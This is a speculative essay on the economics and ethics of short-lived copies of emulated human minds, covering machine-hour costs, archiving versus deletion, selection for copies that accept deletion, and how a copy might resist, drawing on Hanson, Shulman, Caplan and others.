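One machine-hour is the computing time needed to run one emulation at full speed for an hour. An ordinary emulated lawyer who works 8 hours a day uses three machine-hours for each hour of work, while a short-lived copy who works steadily from 9:00 to 17:00 uses one. If Ruth's copy gets upset and spends her last hour writing letters, and needs a supervisor with her for that hour, the firm uses nine machine-hours to get seven hours of work. That is about 1.3 machine-hours for each hour of work, still less than half of what the ordinary lawyer uses.

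She would have to be much more trouble than this before the firm stopped using short-lived copies. If she did no work after 13:00 and needed a supervisor all afternoon, the firm would use 12 machine-hours to get four hours of work, no better than with the ordinary lawyer. So ordinary dread, or even sulking, probably wouldn't make short-lived copies unprofitable. But a copy who sabotaged the contract or leaked the client's secrets could easily cost the firm more than it had saved.

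Screening is cheap if the firm uses the same snapshot many times, because it pays for the tests only once. Extra pay is harder to arrange, since the copy can't spend it after 17:00. The firm could give her an hour off in a virtual garden first, which would cost another machine-hour. It could also pay the continuing Ruth instead, but that would help only if the copy cared about her.

Threats might cost the firm less than extra pay. Hanson argues in his book that pain must be a poor way to motivate skilled workers, because modern employers so rarely use it. In his review at Econlib, Caplan answers that free workers would quit if an employer hurt them, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked hard because they feared execution. Fear of execution is unlikely to motivate a copy already due for deletion at 17:00, so the employer would have to threaten her with pain or threaten her siblings.

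Almost all the savings come from stopping the copy rather than erasing her. Shulman writes that the firm would delete each copy to give her computing power to the next one, but saving her 17:00 state to storage frees the processor just as well. Erasing her saves the firm only the cost of storage, and may leave it with a more reluctant worker. The case for deletion therefore depends heavily on how much storage costs.

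### Running retired copies slowly

The firm could keep Ruth's copy running at a much slower speed. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says that short-lived copies "end or retire" after a few hours, while other emulations work for perhaps a subjective century and then retire to a slower speed. His book calls slow retirement "very cheap", because the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed. Hanson expects this to hold for speeds up to at least a million times faster or slower than a human's. An emulation running at a thousandth of human speed would need about a thousandth of the hardware needed to run it at human speed.

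The small costs add up, though. Suppose Ruth's firm has one machine that runs emulations at human speed. It starts three copies a day, each of whom works for eight hours, so the machine is always busy. The firm retires every copy at a thousandth of full speed and never deletes any. Each day's retirees take up another 0.003 of a machine, so after about 333 days the retirees fill a second machine. After ten years they fill about eleven, while the firm still uses only one machine for work.

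Falling hardware prices considerably reduce the cost of keeping a copy. The table shows this cost relative to the initial price of a full-speed machine. The last column shows the amount needed to fund one copy's retirement forever, ignoring interest.

| Time for hardware prices to halve | Retirees' bill after 333 days | Highest the bill ever gets | One copy's permanent retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
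| Never | 1 machine | No limit | No limit |
| Two years | 0.73 of a machine | 1.16 machines, after 2.9 years | 25 machine-hours |
| One year | 0.53 of a machine | 0.58 of a machine, after 1.4 years | 13 machine-hours |
| One month | Under 0.001 of a machine | 0.05 of a machine, after six weeks | 1 machine-hour |

If hardware prices keep halving, the bill for keeping retired copies eventually shrinks, because prices fall faster than the number of retirees grows. But if prices halve every two years, a copy's retirement still costs about three times as much as the eight machine-hours she worked. She could just about afford this at the top of Hanson's range for wages, where she would earn four times the cost of her hardware. After paying for the hardware she used that day, she would have 24 machine-hours' worth of pay left, whereas a copy earning subsistence wages would have nothing left for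 retirement.

Cheaper hardware doesn't reduce the retirees' share of the machines. After 333 days they still take up as much hardware as the workers, and if wages fall with hardware prices, so does the firm's income. The firm benefits from falling prices only if it sets aside the money to run each copy when that copy retires, or if its workforce keeps growing.

Money set aside would also earn interest, so the cost of keeping copies depends heavily on how fast the economy grows. Hanson assumes that an emulation economy doubles every month. If hardware prices stayed the same and the retirement fund grew at that rate, each copy would need only about one machine-hour. Caplan considers monthly doubling absurd, and says in his Econlib review that he would be amazed if emulations even doubled today's annual growth rate. With a return of 6% a year, each copy would need about 150 machine-hours, or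 nearly 19 days of work for one day's employment.

A retirement like this may not be worth much to the copy. At a thousandth of human speed, she experiences less than nine hours in a calendar year. Hanson thinks the age of emulations might last only a year or two before something else replaces it, in which case she might get 18 hours. She would do better in the economy he describes, where a typical emulation runs a thousand times faster than a human. If she slowed to a thousandth of that speed, she would live at human speed and might have two years.

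Slow retirees also depend on a society that changes very quickly from their point of view. Caplan makes this argument about biological humans. Fast emulations could live through thousands of years in one calendar year, so even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing the humans' property, he estimates the risk at around 40% a year. Slow retirees would be in much the same position, and Hanson agrees that instability, rather than the price of hardware, would limit how long they lived.

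The firm could cut the bill by slowing the retirees further. At a millionth of human speed, the 25 machine-hours become a minute and a half, but the retiree experiences only about half a minute a year. Slowing her down eventually stops saving money. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) reports Hanson's reasoning that an emulation needs computing power in proportion to her speed, but about the same amount of memory at any speed. Once memory costs as much as computing, halving her speed again saves only a quarter of the total.

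Hanson used the prices of computing and memory at the time to estimate that this point was between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. Grace remarks that "immortality looks a lot like dying" at such speeds. A retiree running at the middle speed would experience about three seconds in a thousand years.

### Storing, merging and longer careers

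Grace's figures also imply a price for archiving. At the most expensive end of Hanson's range, memory and computing cost the same at a millionth of human speed, so holding a stopped emulation in memory costs a millionth as much as running her. Suppose again that hardware prices halve every two years. Storing the 17:00 state of Ruth's copy for ever would then cost as much as running her for another minute and a half. On the middle estimate, it would cost less than running her for a hundredth of a second. Ordinary archive storage would probably be cheaper, since it can be much slower than the memory a running emulation needs.

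Hanson's estimate that emulations could afford a snapshot every five subjective minutes supports this. At that rate, Ruth's eight-hour working day would include 96 snapshots, and keeping one more at the end would add about 1% to their cost. However, a firm could save money by overwriting ordinary backups, while it would have to keep storing an archived copy.

The amount of data an archive would have to hold is uncertain. In 1994 Hanson assumed that a brain model would need 10^15 bits of memory, or 125 terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate for a map of a whole human brain is at least 16 million times larger. A running model may not need everything in the map, but if it did, archiving would be far more expensive than calculated here. But Ruth's copies are almost identical in the morning, so the firm might store only what changed during the day.

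An archive can also be useful to the firm. If the contract leads to a dispute next year, the firm could wake the copy who drafted it and ask what she meant by clause 14. Hanson expects courts to use archived copies as evidence of what people knew and intended. Archiving also suits businesses with busy seasons, because a copy who has already learned the job can start again in December.

Falling hardware prices may improve an archived copy's chances of running again. If prices halve every two years, after twenty years a machine costs about a thousandth of what it does now. The money that would run Ruth's copy at a thousandth of full speed today could then run her at full speed, provided that she waited in storage and someone kept the promise for twenty years. Hanson's emulation economy might not last that long.

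Giving each copy a longer career would avoid most of the endings. One lawyer working for a year could do the work of 365 copies who each lasted a day, and she would learn the job. But because she has to rest, she would need two or three times as much hardware for each hour of work. The extra hardware might be worth its cost in jobs that reward experience, but in other jobs a firm that insisted on long careers would lose business to one that didn't. Long careers would also end eventually. Hanson expects brains to become less flexible with experience and to stop being competitive after a few subjective centuries.

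A redundant copy's memories might instead be merged into a similar copy. One reader suggested this in the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, but didn't know whether it was feasible. Nobody can estimate the cost of merging yet, because nobody knows how to do it. Hanson mentions it only as a variation on his main scenario.

Even if merging cost nothing, it would have limits. Suppose that merged memories use up a brain's flexibility as fast as ordinary experience does, and that a mind can take in 200 years of experience before it has to retire. If the continuing Ruth merged a day's memories from each of a thousand copies every day, she would reach that limit in about 73 days. Merging would therefore suit someone who makes a few copies a week much better than someone whose firm makes thousands.

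### Which uses would still need deletion?

Competition would push firms strongly to *stop* copies, because doing so could cut their hardware costs by half or more. The pressure to *erase* them is much weaker once archiving is cheap. Even on the expensive estimate, erasing a copy who has worked for eight hours saves the firm about 90 seconds of machine time, or 0.3% of what she used. If the promise of an archive made Ruth's copy work well for two more minutes before 17:00, the work gained would outweigh the machine time needed to keep her. Whether archiving her would also be morally better is a separate question.

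Using peak-state snapshots would therefore not require deleting copies, and neither would most training. Storing a million failed trainees would cost about as much as three machine-years, on the high estimate, whereas training each of them for a year would have taken a million machine-years. Replacing workers before their loyalties change requires only removing them from their posts. A government might still worry that its enemies would wake an archived officer who had begun to have doubts.

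The best reason to erase a copy is that she knows something. If a treaty inspector is archived, somebody could run her again and question her. The same goes for the police copy who read a family's letters and the copy of Ruth who saw a rival's accounts. Some secrets go out of date, and for those an archive sealed for ten years might be enough. Deletion also has a weakness, because the inspected country would have to be sure that nobody had secretly saved the inspector first.

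An archive also has to be secure against thieves. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole one copy of an upload could secretly duplicate her millions of times and use torture to force the duplicates to work. A copy who took this seriously might prefer deletion to storage in a badly guarded archive. Storing the copy often adds little danger, though, because the firm keeps the 9:00 snapshot anyway, and a thief who wants a fresh and willing lawyer would rather steal that.

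The 17:00 state is worth more to somebody who wants to know what Ruth's copy found out. If the truth about its accountant would ruin the client, the client might pay the firm far more than the price of 90 seconds of machine time to make sure nobody could ever wake the copy.

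## Would competition select copies that accept deletion?

A firm that plans to delete its copies at the end of the workday would rather employ people who don't mind being deleted. If such people earn more than others and spend the money on further copies of themselves, most emulations might eventually accept deletion, even though most humans don't. This could start with a few unusual people and wouldn't require human nature to change.

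### Values that copy exactly

Evolution can change a population's values if people differ in their values, pass them on, and have more or fewer descendants because of them. Among humans this is slow, because children share their parents' values only loosely and a generation takes decades. Hanson mentioned the Hutterites, a religious group who averaged nine children per family for a century, as an example of a minority that might eventually dominate. But he thought the world was changing too fast for evolution to catch up.

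Copying removes the delay, because Ruth's copy starts with her exact values and can work immediately. A copy family can therefore grow as fast as somebody will pay for its hardware. As wages fall, only people willing to work for very little keep making copies. Hanson expected the values of the few early uploads most extreme in this respect to become dominant soon afterwards. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with "extreme and pliable values", who would be most likely to repay the cost of their hardware.

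He applied the same reasoning to death. Suppose a copy of Ruth can spend a month trying to win a new client. She has a one in ten chance of succeeding, which would pay for 15 months of hardware. If she fails, she runs out of money and the operator deletes her. A family that takes a hundred of these chances uses 100 months of hardware and gets back 150 on average, but about ninety of its copies are deleted. A family that won't accept those deletions keeps its original 100 months. If this happens often enough, nearly everyone will belong to a family that accepts deletion.

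Competition wouldn't favour recklessness, though. Hanson calculated that evolution should favour people who are nearly neutral about risk in the long run but have roughly logarithmic values over short periods. Such a family would stake many copies on a good gamble but never its whole fortune. People who copied themselves just because they liked having copies around would multiply at first but then lose out, because they would spend money on company while more careful families invested theirs.

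### Loving life and accepting its end

Hanson also predicted that most uploads would value life "even when life is hard or short". This seems to conflict with his prediction that they would be relaxed about losing it.

The two predictions concern different decisions. When Ruth considers making a copy, she asks whether the copy would be glad to have existed. Somebody who thinks one interesting day is much better than nothing will agree to far more copies than somebody who thinks only a long life is worth starting. The comparison with a forgotten party is instead about ending a life. A person could both think a short life worth starting and accept its end calmly.

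In many people, however, valuing a short life and accepting its end probably don't go together. The copy's reasons for enjoying her day, such as the new colleague and the puzzle about the accountant, are also her reasons for wanting another. Someone who loves life and hates endings would happily agree to fork at 8:59 and then resist deletion at 17:00. Someone who neither loves life nor hates endings would see little point in making copies, and might give up when life got hard. Hanson's argument depends on people who value a short life for itself and don't mind that it is short. Nobody seems to have measured how common such people are.

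Workers who run for years, by contrast, have to care enough about staying alive to keep earning their rent. So competition would favour something more like a willingness to be deleted when deletion is profitable than a general indifference to death.

### Twenty per cent a round

Small advantages compound when families reinvest what they earn. Suppose two families of emulated contract lawyers start out equal in size, but the copies in one accept deletion calmly, and that family gets 20% more work out of the same hardware. If each family spends all its income on hardware for the next round of copies, the calm family will be 1.2 times as large as the other after one round, about six times as large after ten, and about 95 times as large after 25.

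Both families may grow at first. But the calm family can pay more for hardware, and eventually it bids the rent up to the most it can pay. From then on, the other family can't cover its costs and loses a sixth of its copies every round. Shulman expects a modest advantage to eliminate self-concerned emulations in this way.

A 20% gap is quite plausible. In the earlier example of a copy who spends her last hour writing letters while a supervisor sits with her, the firm uses nine machine-hours to get seven hours of work. A calm copy does eight hours of work in eight machine-hours, which is 29% more per machine-hour. So dread too mild to make short-lived copies unprofitable could still ruin the families who feel it.

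By the same arithmetic, a family that agrees to stop but insists on an archive would fall behind much more slowly. On the high estimate of storage costs, archiving each copy adds about 0.3% to the cost of her day. At that rate, the family would take about 1,500 rounds to fall behind by a factor of 95. Competition would therefore select strongly against copies that refuse to stop, but hardly at all against copies that refuse only to be erased.

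A family's success also depends on more than calmness. A family that minds deletion still wins if its lawyers are better and it gets 25% more work from its hardware as a result. And a rare type takes time to spread. If one lawyer in a thousand belongs to the calm family at the start, that family needs about 38 rounds to reach half of the total. With monthly rounds, that is longer than the year or two Hanson expects the age of emulations to last, although a family that reinvested every day would get there in under six weeks.

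In *Book Review*, a discussion of *The Age of Em*, Alexander describes selection through volunteering. Some emulations won't mind losing a copy and will offer to make copies for short tasks, and "the economy will leave you behind" if you won't do the same. He adds that even if something horrifies 99% of people, such a society can ignore them by copying the 1% who accept it.

Competition could select copies that accept deletion if the few people who accept it include some who are good at the job. Suppose that one lawyer in a hundred is calm about deletion, that a firm wants a lawyer in the top 1% for skill, and that the two traits are unrelated. Only one lawyer in 10,000 has both. If a thousand lawyers have been scanned, the chance that at least one of them has both is about 10%. Hanson thought that if scanning was expensive, or hardware very cheap, copies of the first few dozen uploads might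 fill nearly all jobs. Attitudes to deletion across the workforce would then depend on those few dozen people, who may have been chosen for unrelated reasons.

### How a family could become a superorganism

The people in Hanson's argument don't mind losing a copy, but unlike the members of a superorganism, they needn't share any aims. Shulman thinks it hardly matters why the members are willing to be deleted, and describes several ways a family could come to accept deletion.

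One way to get copies that accept deletion is to scan the right people. Some already agree with Parfit about identity, and others, like the soldier, would die for a cause. Shulman also gives the example of a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results and might approve of replacing one emulation with another that will do more good. He expects the best candidates to combine some mix of these views with high productivity.

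Training could then strengthen whatever loyalty they started with. A family could teach thousands of copies in different ways, see which ones stayed loyal, and start the next generation from them. The Tibetan monastics still feared annihilation after years of study, so this may be difficult, but a monastery can't test different methods on copies of the same novice.

Even a selfish person has a reason to train herself to care about her copy-siblings. In Shulman's example, A is about to become B and C. Suppose that B will later have the chance to give up two hours of running time so that C gains five. B will refuse if she cares only about her own future, but A counts both copies' hours equally and would gain three hours overall if B accepted. So A should try to do the training before she forks, because afterwards B will have no more reason to want it than to give up the two hours.

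Shulman lists gains from loyalty that don't depend on short tasks. For example, a family that has trained an unusually good lawyer makes the most money by limiting how many copies of her it puts on the market. Ordinary copies would each be tempted to make a few more of themselves, while members of a superorganism could keep to the limit without courts to enforce it.

Shulman also gives a military example, in which two powers have weapons that would let either destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. Ordinary people would see that as a disaster, but superorganisms could replace the lost members on hardware built with the spoils, and would regard the war as no worse than a normal day's deletions. A country that banned superorganisms might be poorer than its rivals and easier to intimidate. Shulman therefore expects superorganisms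 to predominate unless some worldwide authority can control the competition.

### Why a trait can spread when its owner leaves no descendants

Selection could favour calmness about deletion even if a copy is deleted at 17:00 and no copies are made from her, because her tendency to be calm was already in the 9:00 snapshot. If the copies started from that snapshot work well and accept deletion calmly, the firm starts more copies from it, so selection acts on snapshots through the behaviour of their copies.

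Living things have similar arrangements. Cells on the surface of human skin harden, die and flake off without leaving descendants. The genes that make them die on time have lasted because egg and sperm cells carry the same genes and do better in a body with good skin. Most worker ants never breed either. In 2008 Adam Tofilski and colleagues described a Brazilian species, *Forelius pusillus*, that closes its nest every evening. A few workers stay outside to kick sand over the entrance, and most of them don't survive the night. The queen inside produces more workers that will do the same.

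In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when such behaviour should spread. *Hamilton's rule* is

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and *r* is their relatedness, which is roughly the chance that both have inherited the same copy of a gene. Full siblings in humans have a relatedness of a half, so a sacrifice has to bring a sibling more than twice what it costs. The cells of one body have a relatedness of 1, apart from mutations. For them the rule becomes *b* > *c*, and any sacrifice that helps more than it costs can spread.

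Copies started from the same snapshot also have a relatedness of 1 for everything that was in it. Suppose letting Ruth's copy run past 17:00 would eventually add one copy to the family, while giving her hardware to a fresh copy would add 1.5. A tendency to accept deletion would then spread, because 1.5 is more than 1. It would not spread between ordinary siblings, because their relatedness is only 0.5, which reduces the 1.5 to 0.75.

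The rule doesn't cover anything the copy has picked up since 9:00. If she becomes frightened at 16:00 or comes to accept deletion at 16:55, nobody inherits the change, and tomorrow's copy will have to reach that acceptance again. Selection can only favour a morning state that tends to lead to a cooperative afternoon.

Competition also acts much more directly on Ruth's readiness to fork at 8:59 than on her copy's feelings at 16:59. Her readiness determines how many copies there will be, whereas the copy's feelings matter only if they affect the family's income. A copy who is terrified but drafts perfectly until the last minute costs the family no money. Competition would remove the letter-writing and the need for a supervisor, but it could easily leave copies terrified.

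### Why feelings need not follow the rule

Hamilton's rule describes which traits spread over many generations, so it doesn't predict what the first copies will feel. They will feel what humans feel. A relatedness of 1 has always been rare among humans, because only about one birth in 250 produces identical twins, so our ancestors had little chance to evolve a special devotion to exact duplicates.

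People also can't sense relatedness directly. In 2007 Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides found that adults were more willing to help a brother or sister if they had lived together longer as children, or if they had seen their mother caring for that sibling as a baby. Ruth's copy has neither kind of history with the continuing Ruth, because she remembers being the only Ruth in their childhood.

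Evolution had millions of years to fit the behaviour of skin cells and ants to the rule, and a skin cell has no fear to overcome. Selection among copies could draw only on scanned people, each with a complete human survival drive, and on whatever changes experience and editing can make to them. Hanson believed that human values vary enough to meet an emulation economy's needs without drugs or torture. In support, he suggested that members of a million-copy family would try hard to be different, as he thought identical twins raised together do. That would give selection more variation to act on, but copies who take pride in being unlike their siblings are also less likely to die for them.

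### Would contracts be enough?

Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, agrees that coordination can bring huge gains but doubts that it takes much devotion, because property, contracts and trade already achieve most of what Shulman wants from loyalty. Farmers who couldn't get enough food from their land have long faced starvation, and better farmers have often displaced them, without anyone needing to be devoted to the common good. Emulations, unlike farmers, can agree to the terms of a copy's life before it starts, including that it will end when the copy can no longer pay. Hanson accepts that this would select for people who go along with such deals peacefully, but thinks the selection would probably be much weaker than a superorganism would require.

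Hanson also thinks that keeping values the same across many minds takes a lot of resources. Shulman's methods seem to him to assume that this is no harder than letting values vary, as if they were a small file to be copied. In practice, workers who adapt to different jobs change their values along with their skills, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of effort. A family that keeps resetting everyone to one central version avoids this, but it loses what the workers have learned, and the version that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution has already shaped humans for life in loyal teams, and Hanson suspects that pushing them further in that direction would damage something else, such as their mental agility. Organisms and firms share values closely on a small scale and much less on a large one, and he expects the same of emulations.

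This is a good reply to the idea that one superorganism would take over the world, but it is less convincing about the last hour of a copy's life. Contracts usually work because each side has something to lose later, and by 16:59 the copy has nothing to lose. One possible remedy, from Hanson's 1994 article, is for lenders to refuse anyone whose copy-sibling has deliberately defaulted. But that penalty falls on the copy's family and deters her only if she cares about them, so the remedy still depends partly on the loyalty Shulman describes.

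If a copy doesn't accept deletion, the firm has to rely on its power to stop her from resisting. That may be enough, since the farmers in Hanson's comparison starved without ever agreeing to it. Where the firm has complete control, a copy's willingness matters only for the trouble it saves, and selection for willingness would fade once that trouble became small.

### Would employers copy the most docile people?

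Caplan expects competition to favour docility, a simpler trait than loyalty or a theory of identity. He asks why firms that copy only a tiny, hand-picked group wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life and never complain. In a later exchange, Caplan (2016) explained that a docile slave is more profitable because his owner needn't spend anything on frightening him, which is why owners used to send rebellious slaves to professional "breakers". Caplan (2016) concluded that most emulations would probably be slaves in effect, with little human personality, bred for docility like farm animals. He didn't find this alarming, because he doubts that emulations would be conscious.

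In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reviewed research on slavery and hiring for evidence about docility. Psychologists class docility as part of passivity, which is associated mainly with neuroticism, and neurotic people tend to be less productive. Passivity is also associated with agreeableness, and only that link suggests better work in most jobs. Hanson found no data on how docility affected slave prices in the American South. Buyers there paid more for artisans, for example, and for slaves guaranteed not to run away. The higher price for that guarantee counts somewhat against Hanson, because not running away is close to what a firm would want from Ruth's copy at 17:00.

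In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson grants that emulations might be somewhat more submissive than today's workers. Working habits have varied before. Men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, yet they were still recognisably human. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson adds that traits that seem to waste an employer's time are often useful. People who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and workers who do only the task in front of them lose out to colleagues who cultivate allies.

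How far this protects Ruth's personality depends on the job. A lawyer who gave in to whoever spoke most firmly would negotiate very badly. But if she has only an hour to check the numbering of clauses, hardly any of the useful traits Hanson describes would have time to matter. Long-running workers are harder for a human owner to dominate. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, calculated that an owner who checked on ordinary emulations once a day would see them only once every three or four years of their subjective time, which he compared to supervising sailors on the longest voyages. Short-lived copies would be much easier to supervise, so docility might well be most common among the copies the firm means to delete.

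Docility differs from accepting deletion. A docile copy submits to deletion because she is told to, and she may be miserable about it. A person can also be willing to die without being docile, as with a soldier who would die for her country but might be impossible to manage in an office.

### Does competition reward a will to survive?

In *Embracing competitive developments*, the neuroscientist Randal Koene also assumes competition at every scale but seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He argues that the strongest requirement for any successful thinking being is a consistent system of rewards aimed at its own survival. Minds that lose this fixed purpose may become nihilistic, and then become passive, kill themselves or lose out to rivals who care more about resources and staying alive. For this reason, he suspects that most changes to the human mind would endanger its survival.

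Koene and Hanson may be talking about the survival of different things. Koene wants the *pattern* of a mind's functions to last, and a family that deletes a thousand copies a day while guarding its snapshot preserves that pattern well. Still, he identifies a real danger for anyone who wants calm copies, which is that their indifference might spread beyond deletion. A copy who has stopped caring whether she exists at 17:01 might also stop caring whether the contract is any good, or whether a thief steals the snapshot. The most successful families would have to accept losing a copy while still fiercely protecting the family. That combination is possible, since parents can neglect their own safety while fiercely protecting their children, but the human survival drive is mostly a drive to preserve oneself.

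Within a family of copies, selection can favor refusing deletion. A copy who escapes and copies herself elsewhere leaves descendants, unlike siblings who accept deletion. If her descendants double every week, there will be over a million after 20 weeks, all starting from the state of someone who refused.

Bodies face this problem with cancer, in which cells that should have stopped dividing or died go on multiplying. Nearly all cancer cells eventually die with the body because they cannot spread to another body. One exception is a tumour that dogs pass on when they mate, which has outlived the dog it started in by thousands of years. A copy family has similar protection as long as every new copy comes from the 9:00 snapshot, because that snapshot never includes the refuser's later state. The protection fails if the refuser can reach hardware outside the firm's control. It also weakens if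 the firm takes new snapshots from long-running workers, because nobody has tested how those workers would behave at 17:00.

The argument that competition favours acceptance therefore depends on good security. If copies can escape easily, competition will favour the ones who do.

### Beliefs that spread whether or not they are true

The philosopher Pete Mandik (2015) thinks the debate about whether people survive uploading is at an impasse. In *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy*, he argues that the belief that they do would spread anyway. He calls people who bet on survival without knowing whether they are right *metaphysically daring*.

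Mary believes that she can survive through backups, so she has many made and stores them in different places. Each backup shares her belief and makes more backups when an operator restores it. Bob believes that a backup would be somebody else and refuses to have any. After enough fires and floods, many people who think like Mary remain, but nobody who thinks like Bob does. The argument works equally well for what Mandik calls *quasi-beliefs*, states that produce the same words and actions as the original's beliefs. Mandik uses the term to avoid assuming that an emulation can really believe anything.

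Those who are more daring have a further advantage because they can store more backups. Jane accepts backups only if they record her brain down to the molecule, while Mary accepts a coarser record that takes up less memory. Mandik cites an estimate of 10^15 bits for a human brain, and another of one terabyte (about 8 × 10^12 bits) for a file of somebody's mannerisms, memories, feelings and beliefs. A person who thought the terabyte was enough could store about 125 backups in the space needed for one brain.

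A labour market must limit this. If the coarse version of Mary is a poor lawyer, nobody will pay to run her, however sincerely she believes she has survived. But as long as the backups can do the job, nothing in the process checks whether the belief is true. If a later society of emulations unanimously believes that people survive copying, that will be very weak evidence that they do, because the people who disagreed didn't make copies.

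Mandik's argument is about copy-descendants. Mary continues from her latest backup, and her belief gives her no reason to accept deletion while she is alive and well. To accept deletion as a short-lived copy, she would also have to believe that she survives in a copy-sibling who remembers nothing since 9:00. That belief is more daring, but it should spread in the same way, because it lets a family use short-lived copies without distress. The gains could be large. Alexander describes a scheme from Hanson's world in which thousands of copies pool their retirement savings, one is chosen at random to survive, and the rest disappear. Probably only people who saw the survivor's retirement as their own, or close to it, would sign up.

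### Thinking it isn't death, and being willing to die

A copy who thinks she will live on in her sibling, a copy who is willing to die, and a docile copy would all accept deletion in ordinary circumstances. They differ in when they would stop cooperating and in who has a reason to copy them.

| Why the copy accepts deletion | When she would refuse | Who has most reason to copy her |
|---|---|---|
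| She thinks she will go on in another copy | When no similar copy or snapshot remains, or when she has diverged too far | The person herself, and her lenders |
| She thinks she will die for something worth dying for | When her death would do nothing for her family or cause | Her family, or a government |
| Somebody told her to | When somebody more forceful tells her not to | An employer |

Hanson's 1994 argument favours the first kind of copy, while Shulman's superorganism could contain either of the first two. The first kind has a clear advantage in routine work, because a copy who regards the day as one she won't remember doesn't need a cause to die for. A soldier may be ready to die for her country, but few people would die to draft an indemnity clause, and a devoted copy would have to believe every day that such a task was worth dying for. Devotion is more useful when the loss is too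 large to regard as forgetting, as when a treaty inspector has worked for a year and knows secrets that nobody is allowed to keep.

A firm that watched only how its copies behaved at 17:00 might not know why they were calm. It would find out if a fire at noon destroyed its snapshots, the continuing Ruth and all but one of her copies. If the remaining copy had been calm because she expected to go on in somebody else, she would now have as much to lose as any human, and she would object to being deleted.

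## What would a copy do if it no longer agreed to be deleted?

Suppose that the short-lived copy of Ruth agreed in the morning to be deleted, but by 16:00 she wants to be alive tomorrow. The operator can still stop her at 17:00 by halting a program, which is easier than dismissing a human employee. She has an hour left, a nearly finished contract, and awkward information about an accountant.

### Asking, bargaining and refusing

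The copy would probably start by asking for more time, since she loses nothing by asking and it doesn't commit her to a fight. She is more likely to ask if she knows the deadline and has something particular to finish before it.

If the firm says no, she could bargain. Suppose the contract is due that evening and a fresh copy would need seven machine-hours to catch up with her. Running her for another hour takes only one machine-hour, so the firm should be willing to give her several more hours rather than lose the draft.

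Her position is weaker than it looks, because the firm can save her state before the conversation starts. If she refuses to finish, the operator can restore the saved state and try a different reply on a copy who doesn't know about the first conversation. After ten attempts he may well find a promise or a tone of voice that works. Human negotiators sometimes rehearse with a colleague, but they can't rehearse with the person they are about to face.

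A firm could also avoid arguing with a copy about its deletion by choosing its snapshots carefully. In "Lena", a 2021 short story by qntm, operators keep using a very old snapshot of the first man uploaded because he wakes up cheerful and ready to work, while most other uploads wake up confused and then panic. A real firm would plausibly have the same incentive to reuse a cooperative snapshot.

A copy can do poor work without the firm's agreement, and it may not be deliberate, because a frightened lawyer makes mistakes. Deliberately bad work gains her nothing, so she would need another motive, such as resentment or the hope that firms will stop using short-lived copies. Open refusal is worse for her, because the operator can respond by stopping her at 16:10. Refusing makes sense as a protest, or if she thinks somebody with authority over the firm will hear about it.

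The copy's remaining option is outside help from the continuing Ruth, the new colleague or a court. Her chances then depend on whether anyone outside cares what happens to her and whether the law gives them any power to act. Shulman writes that self-concerned emulations facing deletion "would prefer to escape", but a copy who prefers to live may still do nothing if she sees no chance of success.

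The copy's beliefs affect how soon she might object to being deleted. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead or dying for later revival, reports that some supporters of emulation regard every branch as a distinct person from the moment it begins, so that ending it would be death. A copy of someone who believes this might object as soon as she starts running. One respondent remarked that a faithful emulation of a person who was enthusiastic about surviving this way would, by definition, go on expressing enthusiasm. That is true at first, but being faithful to the snapshot only guarantees the attitudes the copy starts with. A copy who has run for a year has had time to change her mind and has more to lose.

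### The last hour

A worker usually behaves well partly because she wants to be paid, keep her job and get a good reference. Economists call the difficulty that arises when these reasons run out the *last-period problem*, although it can also affect behavior well before the last period.

Suppose an hour of careful work takes 2 points of effort from the copy and is worth 5 points to the firm. If she coasts, she spends no effort and the firm gets nothing. Money is no use to her, so the firm rewards her with breaks. At the end of each hour, it can give her a break that is worth 3 points to her, and the firm loses 3 points by giving it. If both sides keep to this from 9:00 to 16:00, she works seven careful hours and gets seven breaks. The copy comes out 7 points ahead and the firm 14.

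However, there can be no break after 17:00, so a copy who cares only about herself will coast from 16:00. The firm knows she will do this whatever it does, so at 16:00 it has no reason to give her the break she has just earned. She expects this at 15:00, so she coasts from then on, and the firm has no reason to give her the 15:00 break either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier hour back to 9:00, so she coasts all day, the firm gives her no breaks, and neither side benefits.

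Real people don't behave quite like this. In 1986 Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported an experiment in which students played 25 games of ten rounds each. Both players did better if they cooperated, but each could gain by cheating. Experienced players mostly cooperated until shortly before the end. Over the later games, they started cheating a little earlier.

Ruth's copy never gets that practice, because she wakes at 9:00 with no experience of last hours. The firm may have watched hundreds of them, so if cooperation unravels, it will probably be the first to work out that it could skip the breaks. It can remove that temptation by making the breaks automatic, which leaves only the hour from 16:00 to 17:00 in doubt. If it lost that hour, the firm would still get seven hours of work from eight machine-hours, far better than it gets from a lawyer who has to sleep. It should worry more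 about a copy with nothing to lose who spends the hour doing damage.

The firm could also delete the copy at a random time. Careful work takes 2 points of effort and earns her a 3-point break, but only if she is still running when the hour ends. The effort is therefore worthwhile as long as her chance of continuing is above two-thirds. If that chance were seven in eight after each hour, she would run for eight hours on average and always have a reason to work. She would also know all day that any hour could be her last, and she might be deleted halfway through a clause. Whether a firm may hide the time from her is a separate moral question.

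Threats have the same problem as rewards. Caplan imagines owners using what they learn about one copy against all of them, by threatening horrible pain for anyone who works below her potential. But to punish a copy for bad work in her last hour, the firm would have to keep her running after 17:00. That would use machine time and give her the longer life she wanted, though a painful one. The punishment would also come too late to improve her work, so the firm would have a reason to carry it out only if later copies heard about it.

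### Giving her a reason to finish well

All the usual remedies give the copy some stake in what happens after 17:00. How well they work depends on how much she cares about her copy-siblings. We can express this as a number from 0, if she doesn't care about the continuing Ruth at all, to 1, if she cares about her as much as about herself. This number and the other figures in the table are invented.

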